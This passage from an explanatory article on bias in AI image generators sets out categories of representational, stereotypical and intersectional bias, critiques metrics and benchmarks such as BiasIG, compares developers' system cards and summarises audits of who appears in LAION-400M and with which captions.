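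Image generators also sexualize women of some nationalities much more than others. *Exploring Representational Harms of Generative AI Systems upon Historically Marginalized Populations* (Ghosh, 2026) reports scores from software that detects sexual content, using 50 Stable Diffusion pictures per prompt. The average "sexy" score was 0.77 for "woman from Venezuela", 0.39 for "woman from India" and 0.16 for "woman from the UK". Without the same scores for men, though, we can't tell whether these differences come from nationality alone.

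A grid describes these cases better than a list of three kinds:

| | One attribute | Attributes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears | There are too few women | There are fewer South Asian women than the separate shares of women and South Asian people predict |
| What they appear with | Women are less often doctors than men are | The gap between women and men differs from one ethnic group to another |

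The term "intersectional bias" covers the two different problems in the right-hand column. It is still useful, because an audit that checks one attribute at a time misses both.

### When rarity and association share a cause

Suppose a collection of a million pictures contains only twenty of people from a small ethnic group, all taken during one war. The group is rare in the data and appears only in scenes of war because outside photographers came only to cover the fighting. Recording both an imbalance and an association therefore seems to count one fact twice.

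Adding 180 pictures of weddings, shops and schools raises the group's share tenfold and reduces war to 10% of its pictures. Adding 180 more pictures of the war raises the share just as much, but every picture of the group still shows war. Imbalance and association are therefore separate quantities even when they have the same cause, and adding pictures corrects both only if the new pictures show something other than war.

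A group with few pictures can also seem associated with a trait by chance. If 10% of all pictures show some trait, twenty pictures chosen at random will include at least four with that trait, double the normal rate, about 13% of the time. Across 50 such traits, six or seven would look at least twice as common in the group as elsewhere. With 2,000 pictures, a doubling by chance is practically impossible. Web pictures often come in batches from one event or photographer, though, so the number of pictures can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

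For this reason, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculated no Z scores for groups that made up less than 1% of their LAION-5B sample, or fewer than about 800 of its 79,902 faces. This makes statistical sense, but a group just under the limit could have millions of pictures in the full dataset. The rule also leaves out the groups whose few pictures are most likely to come from a single setting.

An association can also create an imbalance. In the AffectNet experiment, removing only the women with neutral expressions reduced women's share of the whole training set from 50% to about 36%, and removing only the happy women reduced it to 27%. The very large effects for neutral faces may therefore come partly from the imbalance.

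Rarity can create an association in viewers' minds that is absent from the pictures, which psychologists call an illusory correlation. In the usual experiment, people read about a large group and a small group whose members behave badly equally often. Participants in *The moral foundations of illusory correlation* attributed a higher percentage of negative behaviour to the smaller group and rated it less favourably.

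Adding more pictures of the minority group might not be enough to change such impressions. *The road not taken*, a study of how people form lasting false impressions, supports quotas for minority groups but argues that they can't counter every kind of bias, since a prejudiced person may attribute a minority member's friendliness to individual personality. It suggests that depicting majority members with negative traits usually attributed to the minority may sometimes work better. In the formula for data association bias, this narrows the gap by raising the trait's rate outside the group, not by lowering it inside the group.

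### What counting leaves out

Pictures can demean a group even when every group appears equally often and in the same roles. Suppose 1% of the captions for each ethnic group compared the people shown to animals. These captions would have no statistical association with ethnicity, but they would be a much graver insult to Black people, against whom the comparison has long been used. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang et al., 2023) makes a similar point about the "gorillas" label in Google Photos, where neither the word nor the photograph was offensive until the software put them together.

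An auditor could have people judge which pictures are demeaning and compare the rates between groups, but the result would depend on who judges. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), evaluators from several countries rated generated pictures of everyday scenes. They judged 15% of the breakfast pictures demeaning, and birthday pictures got the worst ratings for stereotypes and demeaning content. Swiss evaluators saw stereotypes in the pictures of Switzerland, but noted that the country promotes this idealised image, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators thought stereotypes could harm tourism.

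Balancing the counts can produce offensive pictures. Ghosh cites Google's Gemini, which generated people of colour in Nazi uniforms, although a count by race would have recorded more diversity. Such cases show that the three categories don't cover every harm, but each category still describes a different pattern in the data.

### Other ways to classify the problems

Some classifications sort biases by attribute. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán, 2023) divides the biases of image generators into cultural, socioeconomic, biological and demographic. The list is intended partly as a checklist for developers, and it includes attributes that audits of gender and race don't cover, such as first names, tattoos, body type and disability. But its entry on age covers both the absence of older people and their depiction as dependent, so it combines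 representational and stereotypical bias. Gender comes under "biological" and race under "demographic", so nothing in the list would prompt a developer to check how a model depicts Black women.

The 2024 survey by Wan and colleagues sorts studies by gender, skin tone and geographical culture. Under gender and skin tone, it separates studies of the people a model draws by default from studies of those it draws for particular jobs or characteristics. This roughly matches the difference between imbalance and association. The survey has no separate category for combinations of these traits.

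The six types used by Smith and colleagues are better suited to a finished product than to a dataset. Representation and stereotyping correspond closely to imbalance and association, but they apply to a model's pictures. Amplification means that the proportions in a model's pictures differ from those in its training data. Censorship bias occurs when safety filters block some groups, as when a system refused a request for a photo of a person with bipolar disorder. Fidelity bias means that a model draws some groups less accurately. An auditor can't find any of the last three by examining the training pictures alone.

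The remaining type, composition bias, concerns who does what in a scene. A model asked for a boy feeding a woman may draw a woman feeding a boy. Both pictures contain a woman, a boy and feeding, so a measure of association detects the swap only if it records who is feeding whom. The six types omit intersectional bias. Smith and colleagues note that automated audits that combine attributes usually cover only gender and race.

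Katzman and colleagues classify harms instead of statistical patterns. They studied image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to pictures, and identified four harms to social groups:

- **Reifying** treats a group's boundaries as natural and visible, for example by assuming that a face reveals a person's gender.
- **Stereotyping** spreads over-general beliefs that keep a group in a lower position, for example by tagging female doctors as nurses.
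- **Demeaning** presents a group as less worthy of respect, for example by tagging its wedding clothes "costume".
- **Erasing** fails to recognise a group or things important to its identity, for example by not tagging someone in a hijab as a person.

This classification addresses why a skew matters, which the three data categories leave open, but a count does not directly show which harm is present. Katzman and colleagues compared the four harms with five ways of measuring bias and found that each method could detect all four. For instance, a tagger that uses "doctor" less often for women may be stereotyping them, and one that uses "beautiful" less often for Black people may be demeaning them, but both results are associations between a word and a group. Erasure is also broader than imbalance, since software can fail to recognise a group that appears often in its training data.

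Reducing one of these harms can increase another. Removing the names of social groups from a tagger's vocabulary avoids reifying the groups but may erase them. Giving Black and white football players similar tags may reduce stereotyping but can also hide how race affects the players' lives.

Katzman and colleagues treat the denial of self-identification as a separate harm to individuals. It occurs when a system assigns people an identity without consulting them. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022), a companion paper, counts it as a fifth type of representational harm. Audits of training data can also cause this harm, because they usually assign real people a gender and a race based on their faces.

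## Measuring each category in generated images

An auditor who tests an image generator has to choose the prompts, a way to sort the images, and a baseline to compare the counts with. The right choices depend on the category of bias.

| Category | Prompts | What to count | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational imbalance | Neutral, such as "a person" | Each group's share | A reference distribution |
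| Stereotypical association | Contrasting, such as "a rich person" and "a poor person" | Each group's share for each prompt | Its share for the other prompt |
| Intersectional bias | Neutral or contrasting | Each cell, such as South Asian women | What the separate attributes predict |

### Distance from a reference

If a model draws 20% women for neutral prompts and the reference is equal shares, one gap of 30 percentage points describes the imbalance. With seven racial groups there are seven gaps, and auditors usually want a single number. Shannon entropy, a measure of variety from information theory, provides one:

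$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here p_k is group k's share of the generated people. For 20% women and 80% men, the entropy is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.72. The entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model draws only one gender. The maximum exceeds 1 when there are more than two groups, so auditors often divide by it to keep the scale between 0 and 1.

Entropy treats equal shares as the ideal, and it doesn't show which group is missing, since 80% women would also give 0.72. The Kullback–Leibler divergence lets the auditor choose the reference, q:

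$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

A divergence of zero means a perfect match. If 20% of the people in the generated images are women and the reference is equal shares, the divergence is 0.28, which is 1 minus the entropy. If the reference were 40% women, it would be 0.13.

The divergence barely changes when a small group disappears. If a group makes up 1% of the reference and a model never draws it but keeps everyone else in proportion, the divergence is 0.014, about the same as for a model that draws 43% women instead of 50%. Swapping p and q in the formula makes the result infinite in this case, so the omission is easy to notice, but the result can't be meaningfully averaged with others. Publishing the shares themselves next to any summary number is safer.

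### Contrasting prompts

Data association bias compares how common a role is within each group. An auditor can't calculate it from pictures for "a doctor" and "a person", because the auditor decides how many pictures of doctors to make. The odds ratio avoids this problem. If w₁ and w₂ are the shares of women for the two prompts, it is

$$\text{OR} = \frac{w_1/(1-w_1)}{w_2/(1-w_2)}$$

A faithful model of the invented dataset with equal numbers of men and women but mostly male doctors generates 20% women for "a doctor" and 53% for "a person", so the odds ratio is 0.25 / 1.14 = 0.22. The dataset itself has the same odds ratio, since 20 of its 500 women and 80 of its 500 men are doctors. For the dataset that had few women but no association, the odds ratio is 1. Epidemiologists use the odds ratio for a similar reason when they have chosen how many sick and healthy people to study.

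Using the odds ratio also changes the comparison between older and newer open models. In Porikli and Porikli's comparison of high-income and low-income jobs, the racial gap in percentage points was much smaller in Flux-1 than in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the odds ratios were about 3.3 and 3.1. By this measure, the association between race and income is as strong in the newer model. The ratio is unusable when a model draws no one from a group for one of the prompts, which happens often.

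Entropy can reveal associations too, if an auditor calculates it in two ways. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o's built-in image generator using underspecified prompts for individuals, such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. Men made up 79% of the individuals. An overall split of 79 to 21 has an entropy of 0.74, but OpenAI reports 0.27.

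The two figures probably differ because OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. More than half of the prompts for individuals produced only one gender in 20 tries, so their entropy was zero. The gap between the figures, called mutual information, measures how much the prompt reveals about the gender of the person drawn. It would be zero if every prompt produced the same mix of genders. The first entropy column below comes from the overall shares of men and women, and the second comes from OpenAI.

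| Model and prompts | Men | Entropy of all pictures | Average entropy per prompt | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DALL·E 3, individuals | 86% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o, individuals | 79% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, groups | 56% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

OpenAI concludes that the newer model is less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. That is true of the overall shares, but the gap for individuals is no smaller, so the link between prompt and gender seems to be at least as strong as in DALL·E 3. The gap nearly disappears for groups, probably because the model can put men and women in the same picture.

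### The BiasIG benchmark

*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines many such tests into one benchmark of 47,040 prompts. The prompts cover 179 occupations, 12 pairs of opposite traits such as rich and poor, and 11 social relations such as husband and wife. About a tenth are implicit prompts, which leave sex, race and age open ("a nurse"). The rest are explicit prompts, which also name one of two sexes, three age bands or four races. These test whether a model can draw a group when a user asks for it.

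Luo and colleagues generated eight pictures per prompt with each of eight open models, or about 376,000 pictures per model. They further trained InternVL, a model that answers questions about pictures, on the FairFace photographs, then used it to label the sex, race and age band of the most prominent person in each picture. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already reported the same scores in *BIGbench*, an earlier version of the benchmark, so the results are older than the publication date suggests.

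The explicit score is the percentage of pictures that match the attribute named in the prompt. The implicit score compares the generated shares p with reference shares q, using the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert\,\lVert q \rVert} + 1\right)$$

Both scores are shown here out of 100, and a higher score means less bias. The last column, the manifestation factor, is meant to show what kind of bias a model has, and 50 is neutral.

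| Model | Implicit score | Explicit score | Manifestation factor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SDXL | 89.3 | 92.5 | 62.5 |
| Stable Cascade | 88.9 | 87.3 | 65.2 |
| SDXL Turbo | 87.8 | 89.0 | 62.6 |
| LCM-SDXL | 86.9 | 88.9 | 62.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 86.6 | 87.9 | 64.0 |
| SDXL Lightning | 85.8 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
| Playground 2.5 | 84.8 | 92.3 | 65.4 |
| PixArt-Σ | 82.4 | 95.7 | 64.9 |

The implicit scores make models look less biased than they are. Shares are never negative, so the cosine can't fall below zero and the score can't fall below 50. If the reference is equal shares of men and women, a model that draws only men still scores 85, and one that draws 20% women scores 93.

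The formula also makes attributes hard to compare. If the reference is equal shares, a model that always draws the same group scores 85 when there are two groups but 75 when there are four. Luo and colleagues found that all the models except Stable Diffusion 1.5 did best on sex and worst on race. Some of that difference may come from having two categories for sex and four for race, although the reference shares they used aren't always equal.

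PixArt-Σ has the worst implicit score and the best explicit one. It can evidently draw people of different groups when a prompt names them, so inability doesn't explain its narrow defaults. An audit that used only neutral prompts would not distinguish a model like this from one that can't draw the missing groups.

### Ignorance or discrimination

Luo and colleagues use "ignorance" for a model that favours the same group whatever the prompt, and "discrimination" for one that links some groups with good things and others with bad. These correspond roughly to imbalance and association in a model's output. The manifestation factor is supposed to show which of the two dominates.

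The calculation starts at 0.5 and works through pairs of implicit prompts, one advantageous and one disadvantageous. For each group, let p be its generated share for "rich" and p′ the reference share, and let q and q′ be the same for "poor". The first step measures how far the model is from the reference on both prompts:

$$\alpha = k\left[(p - p')^2 + (q - q')^2\right]$$

The constant k is a weight, and squaring gives large deviations more influence. The second step depends on the direction of the deviations. Luo and colleagues subtract α as a sign of ignorance if the model draws too many members of the group for both prompts, or too few for both. They add α as a sign of discrimination if it draws too many for one prompt and too few for the other. They then average the results for sex, race and age. The 2024 version reversed the plus and minus signs, apparently by mistake, since its explanation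 and values match the later version.

Three invented cases show how the factor behaves:

| Share for "rich" | Share for "poor" | Reference | Deviations in points | Effect on the factor |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 50% | +30 and −20 | Rises by 0.13k |
| 80% | 60% | 50% | +30 and +10 | Falls by 0.10k |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | +10 and −10 | Rises by 0.02k |

The second and third cases have identical pictures, in which the group is 20 points more common among the rich. But this difference counts as ignorance with one reference and as discrimination with the other. An association is a difference between prompts, so it shouldn't depend on a reference. The odds ratio is 2.7 in both cases.

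All eight models have factors between 62 and 66, which Luo and colleagues take as evidence that the training data contain stereotypes and not just too few pictures of some groups. Part of this reasoning is sound. If a model had been trained on few pictures of Black people, and nothing connected them with wealth or poverty, it would generate too few of them for both prompts. When a group is over-represented for one prompt and under-represented for the other, that suggests an association somewhere.

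But Luo and colleagues didn't examine any training data, and the association could have come from elsewhere, such as a text encoder trained on other data. The 2024 version also suggested that data collectors' subconscious stereotypes might have amplified the bias, but generated images can't show whether they did.

The inference is also weaker because, for race, the benchmark uses world population figures as its reference, and these don't distinguish rich people from poor people. If white people are a larger share of the world's rich than of its poor, a model that matched both shares exactly could still count as discriminating. Its training data might then reflect an unequal world accurately, without the exaggeration that Bordalo and colleagues consider typical of stereotypes.

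Luo and colleagues also cite PixArt-Σ as support, since it was trained on a much smaller dataset but has a similar factor. They conclude that the learned associations matter here, not the amount of data. One model is weak evidence for that, since it differs from the others in more than dataset size. The agreement among the eight models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because SDXL Turbo, SDXL Lightning and LCM-SDXL are all faster versions of SDXL.

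Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION's pictures, so researchers could compare its output directly with its training data. They could count who appears in the pictures whose captions contain "rich" or "poor" and check whether each group's share differs between "rich" and "poor" pictures in the same direction as in the model's output.

### Counting by cell

A model can look balanced on gender until a prompt mentions race. Luo and colleagues found an example in SDXL Turbo when they added a race to a prompt for tennis players.

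| Prompt | Women |
|---|---:|
| Tennis player | 50.9% |
| White tennis player | 56.3% |
| Black tennis player | 40.0% |
| East Asian tennis player | 35.3% |
| South Asian tennis player | 21.9% |

An audit of the plain prompt alone would have found almost perfect gender balance. Adding "South Asian" to the prompt cuts the share of women by more than half. Luo and colleagues describe the other groups as balanced, but women also make up well under half of the people in the East Asian pictures. Luo and colleagues don't state how many pictures they used. Most of their percentages are consistent with 320 pictures per prompt, which would put the margin of error at about five points, far too small to explain the drop for South Asian women.

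Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contain few South Asian women playing tennis. A simpler possibility is that the model generates mostly men whenever a prompt contains "South Asian". If the prompt "a South Asian person" also produced about 22% women, the result would have little to do with tennis. Luo and colleagues also picked the tennis prompt as an illustration from a very large set, so its result may be more extreme than most.

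When prompted for couples, none of the eight models could correctly draw an East Asian husband with a white wife, but most could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife. Both prompts contain the same two races and the same two sexes, so the difference lies in how the models combine them. We can call this a failure without a reference distribution because the user specified both people.

Separate totals for gender and race usually don't show how common each combination of the two is. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, 21% of the people generated were women and 19% were Black. Black women could have been anywhere from 0% to 19% of the people generated, and would have been 4% if gender and race were unrelated. Totals give the exact share of a combination only in extreme cases. For "an attractive person", PixArt-Σ generated only people labelled white and young, and 83% of them were women, so 83%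 were young white women.

Once an auditor has counts by cell, a ratio can summarise them. James Foulds and colleagues proposed one in 2020 under the name differential fairness. For a single role, it comes down to

$$\varepsilon = \max_{i,\,j}\; \ln\frac{r_i}{r_j}$$

where r_i is the rate at which people in cell i have the role, and the maximum runs over all pairs of cells. To estimate the rates, an auditor could use prompts such as "a South Asian woman at work" and count the doctors.

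In the invented dataset where the associations cancelled out, the rates were 16% in two cells and 4% in the others, so ε is ln 4, or 1.39. The same calculation for gender alone gives zero. The rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for each group of women, so the gap between women and men can never exceed the largest gap between cells. The ε measured across cells is therefore also an upper limit on the ε for any single attribute.

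A high ε doesn't prove that attributes interact, though. Rates of 20%, 14%, 12% and 6% give an ε of 1.20, even though the effects of gender and race add up. The measure is also sensitive to small cells because it depends only on the most extreme pair. It becomes infinite if one cell has no doctors.

### Grouping pictures without labels

All these counts depend on assigning a gender and a race to people who don't exist. Luo and colleagues report that their labelling model identified sex with 100% accuracy in 1,000 generated pictures, where accuracy means only agreement with ten human annotators who had the same two options. Luo and colleagues left out Latino people because they considered the category impossible to recognise reliably by appearance, whereas OpenAI included it. Neither set of results includes nonbinary people.

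Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid such labels in *Stable Bias*. They first generated 2,040 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2. Their 68 prompts, such as "Photo portrait of a Black woman at work", combined 17 terms for ethnicity with four for gender ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person"). A question-answering model turned each picture into an embedding, and an algorithm sorted the embeddings into 24 clusters of similar pictures.

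They then generated pictures for 146 occupations without naming a gender or ethnicity, and assigned each picture to one of the clusters. The assignment shows resemblance, for instance that a picture of a laboratory technician looks like those the models produce for white men. About 40% of the occupation pictures fell into a single cluster dominated by prompts for white men or for white people with no stated gender. Because the original prompts varied gender and ethnicity together, some clusters also captured combinations of the two. None of DALL·E 2's 210 pictures of laboratory technicians fell into the cluster most associated with Black women.

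To compare the models with the American workforce, Luccioni and colleagues divided the occupations into five groups by their actual share of women. The model columns show the percentage of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender terms.

| Women in these US jobs | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
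| 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of images in "woman" clusters is close to women's share of the workforce in occupations dominated by men or by women, but well below it in mixed occupations. For DALL·E 2, it is below women's share of the workforce in all three groups. The comparison between models is more reliable than the comparison with the workforce, because some pictures of women may land in other clusters, and some of the "woman" clusters also contain many pictures from nonbinary prompts.

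The method avoids labels but loses detail. With 24 clusters for 68 combinations, several identities share a cluster, and one of the larger clusters mixes prompts for Southeast Asian, Black, Indigenous and multiracial people. An auditor who wants to know how often a model depicts South Asian women still needs labels. The clusters also depend on an embedding model that has its own biases.

Luccioni and colleagues also used software to caption images, which showed how readily such software assigns a gender. About 98% of one model's captions contained a gendered word, but only 46% of a second model's answers did when it was asked which word best described the person's appearance. No caption used "non-binary", although captioning pictures of occupations gave the software no particular reason to use it.

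### Wrong labels and small samples

Even a very accurate classifier distorts the share of a small group. If a fraction e of women are labelled as men and the same fraction of men as women, a true share π becomes

$$\pi_{\text{observed}} = \pi(1 - e) + (1 - \pi)e$$

Suppose 10% of the people in a set of generated images are women, and the classifier mislabels 3% of women as men and 3% of men as women. For every 100 people, it would on average correctly label 9.7 of the 10 women and mislabel 2.7 of the 90 men as women, giving an observed share of 12.4% women. If 50% of the people were women, the two errors would cancel out.

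These errors pull every share towards 50%, so they make a biased model look more balanced. They also weaken associations slightly. If the share of women differs by 12 points between two prompts, the measured difference will be 11.3 points (12 × 0.94). An auditor who knows the error rate e can correct for this by subtracting e from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2e, which turns 12.4% back into 10%. This correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes equally often in both directions. Otherwise, the auditor needs a separate error rate for each group, which is hard to estimate for small cells.

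Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Luo and colleagues tested several on their 1,000 generated images. CLIP, which auditors often use for labelling, identified sex correctly 87% of the time, race 71% and age 38%. Random guessing among the three age bands would be right a third of the time. InternVL's accuracy on race rose from 74% to 99% after extra training.

Chance adds a second source of error. To estimate a share p to within a margin m with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

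$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

pictures. For a cell with a share of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 456 pictures. The answer could still be anywhere from 3% to 7%, a wide range for a group that small. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 7,300 pictures.

Small samples also affect simpler measures. OpenAI reports the share of prompts that produced more than one gender in 20 tries, which was 46% for GPT-4o's images of individuals. A model that draws a woman only 5% of the time for a given prompt would pass this test 64% of the time. With eight pictures per prompt, as in BiasIG, a group that appears 5% of the time would be missing about two times in three. Luo and colleagues found that their overall scores hardly changed with a single picture per prompt, but that stability comes from averaging over thousands of prompts and doesn't extend to individual ones.

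Using more pictures per prompt doesn't make up for a narrow choice of prompts. Balestrio used 400 pictures per prompt, enough to estimate each share of women to within five percentage points, but GPT Image 1.5's shares still depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Smith and colleagues found that most studies comparing how well models draw different groups don't account for uncertainty in their conclusions, which makes it hard to tell unfairness from noise.

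### What developers publish

Developers could run these tests on a far larger scale than outsiders, but few publish the results. OpenAI's 2025 addendum is the most detailed example among recent system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's risks and tests. Besides gender, it covers race and skin tone:

| Individuals drawn | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|
| White | 90% | 67% |
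| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |

Variety increased, but East Asian people became rarer, and Southeast Asian people and people with very dark skin stayed at 0%. The prompts mix general descriptions with occupations, so the totals combine representational imbalance with stereotypical association. OpenAI gives no figures for combinations of gender and race.

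OpenAI also tested for the opposite problem, in which a model adds variety where it doesn't belong. Given prompts such as "The founding fathers", GPT-4o drew people with the expected attributes 97% of the time, and DALL·E 3 did so 92% of the time.

AWS's *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) reports that when a prompt required a face but mentioned no gender, 52% of the faces Amazon's image generator produced were female. In a separate test of 14 occupations, including chief executive, judge and cashier, the gender disparity was below 5% in each. AWS doesn't define "disparity" or give the number of pictures. If it means the gap between the shares of men and women, confirming a gap below 5% for one occupation would take about 1,500 pictures when the true split is even. AWS says it has no particular distribution in mind, although these results are very close to equal shares. It reports nothing on race.

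Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) says that specialist teams evaluated representation but doesn't include their results. Two later cards from Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), contain no demographic figures either, though both refer readers to the cards of the underlying Gemini models for some details. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) covers violent and sexual content but not who appears in the pictures.

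OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would use entropy and the frequency of mixed results as key metrics for its progress on gender. Neither appears in its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 or its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), which concentrate on blocking prohibited pictures. OpenAI may still run the tests internally, but outsiders can't use the cards to check whether the newer models draw a wider range of people than GPT-4o did.

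## What an audit of LAION-400M found and how much of it reappears in models

To tell whether a model learned a skew from its training data, researchers need to know who appears in the training pictures and with which captions, as well as what the model generates. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues labelled gender and profession in a billion image-text pairs but did not release the labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the whole dataset and compared the results with models trained on it or on similar data.

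### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes links to pictures, and some stop working over time. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022, which contained about 376 million pictures, or 91% of the original. A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers dropped any box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures. When a human annotator checked 200 pictures, the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had a person without a box.

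Three models that answer questions about pictures labelled the gender in three million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". Girrbach and colleagues took 100,000 boxes, nearly all given the same label by all three models, and used most of them to train a faster classifier for the whole dataset. It gave the agreed label in 97.2% of test cases. This figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the test left out most boxes on which the models disagreed. On two outside datasets with human labels, accuracy was 95% and 90%.

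To train a race classifier, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, then sampled a million boxes for each of seven groups. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested, which left 33.5% of the boxes in the Black sample and 2.7% in the Latino sample. The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance the models associate with each group. It predicted the agreed label about 87% of the time.

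Two people then labelled 648 pictures as a check. Girrbach and colleagues report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For race, the two annotators had a kappa of only 0.654. If the seven groups and "unclear" were equally common, that would mean agreeing on about 70% of the pictures. The classifier's average kappa with the annotators was 0.638, so it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The annotators often disagreed about who looked White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who looked East Asian or Southeast Asian.

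The gender labels are more reliable. The classifier never labelled a person male when the annotators labelled them female, or the reverse. It sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the annotators could see too little of the person to decide.

### Who appears in the dataset

About 42% of the detected people are labelled men and 35% women, and the rest have no clear single gender. Women are about 45% of those with a gender label. Girrbach and colleagues say this imbalance explains why CLIP treats men as the default gender. It may contribute, but it seems too small to be the whole explanation, especially if captions mention gender more often for women than for men.

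Only 17% of the pictures in LAION-400M show both men and women, so a model has many chances to learn links between caption words and one gender. These links would be harder to learn if most pictures were mixed, because a caption describes the whole picture.

About 28% of the detected people are labelled White, roughly four times as many as are labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half have no race label, so people labelled White make up over 56% of those with one.

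The missing labels could skew the results in either direction. In tests, the classifier marked White people as "unclear" more often than others, which suggests their real share is higher than measured. But across the full dataset, its scores for "Black" and "unclear" tended to rise together, so it may also have missed many Black people.

Among LAION-400M's pictures of people, about 603,000 have captions that name the United States and 602,000 have captions that name India, although India has about four times as many inhabitants. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia are also named less often than their populations would suggest. Girrbach and colleagues ran the same classifiers on CC12M, another web collection, with 12 million image-caption pairs. They found a similar mix of people, with a larger share labelled White, so the imbalance is not unique to LAION-400M.

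### Crime, sentiment and sexual content

To measure one harmful association, Girrbach and colleagues found every picture whose caption contained any of 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "fraud". They then compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the dataset:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{share among pictures with crime words}}{\text{share in the dataset}} - 1$$

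| Perceived group | Change with crime words |
|---|---:|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

The Middle Eastern share triples, but from a very low starting point. White people are so common in the dataset that they are probably still the largest group in the crime-related pictures, even after a 22% fall. A model that copied these proportions could draw mostly White people for crime-related prompts while drawing Black and Middle Eastern people more often than it does for other prompts.

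A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a police officer, a victim or a lawyer rather than a criminal, because the list includes "arrest", "homicide" and "prosecution". "Battery" and "conviction" also have meanings unrelated to crime. The figure for Middle Eastern people could be somewhat inflated if the race classifier associates military clothing with being Middle Eastern. Girrbach and colleagues note that pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often contain signs of armed conflict.

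Similarly, the tone of the captions differs between groups. Among non-neutral captions, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The rate was highest for pictures of Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

Captions for women are more positive on average but also more often hateful. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, earlier tested samples of captions with software trained to detect misogyny and racism. They called the percentage it flagged the hate content rate. Girrbach and colleagues applied the same software to all of LAION-400M and found higher rates for pictures of women than for pictures of men. Many high-scoring captions were sexual. The software was built to find hatred of women and immigrants, so it could easily miss abuse of men.

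Soon after LAION-400M was released in 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe published the first audit of it, *Multimodal datasets* (2021), and reported a great deal of sexual content. They used LAION's search page and got pornographic pictures for ordinary words such as "Asian" and "aunty". The page used CLIP to choose its results, so the problem could have come from CLIP rather than the dataset. They therefore searched the captions directly and counted how many matches also had a word such as "porn", "hot" or "adult" in the caption or web address.

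| Word in caption | Matching pairs | With a word from the sexual list |
|---|---:|---:|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe. The percentages in the table are rough, because a search for "adult" would also match a caption for an adult-sized nun costume. If the search counted parts of words, "hot" would also match "photo". "Latina" refers to both ethnicity and gender, so its result may be an early sign of intersectional bias. Confirming this would require the same count for "Latino" and for women of other groups.

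### Topics for 14 combinations of gender and race

Girrbach and colleagues also looked for topics linked to each of 14 combinations of two genders and seven racial or ethnic groups. The model InternVL3-8B wrote a description of every labelled person, and another model turned each description into an embedding. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which break each embedding down into a few features from a large learned set. Each feature tends to capture one recurring theme, and the researchers matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics.

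The features connect groups with topics. If F_j is a feature, i a group and t a topic, the estimated chance of finding the group and the topic together is

$$P(i,t) = \sum_j P(i \mid F_j)\,P(t \mid F_j)\,P(F_j)$$

Girrbach and colleagues used this to calculate pointwise mutual information, which measures whether two things occur together more often than chance predicts. They combined the results from 24 autoencoders. The table lists some of the highest-ranking topics for eight of the groups.

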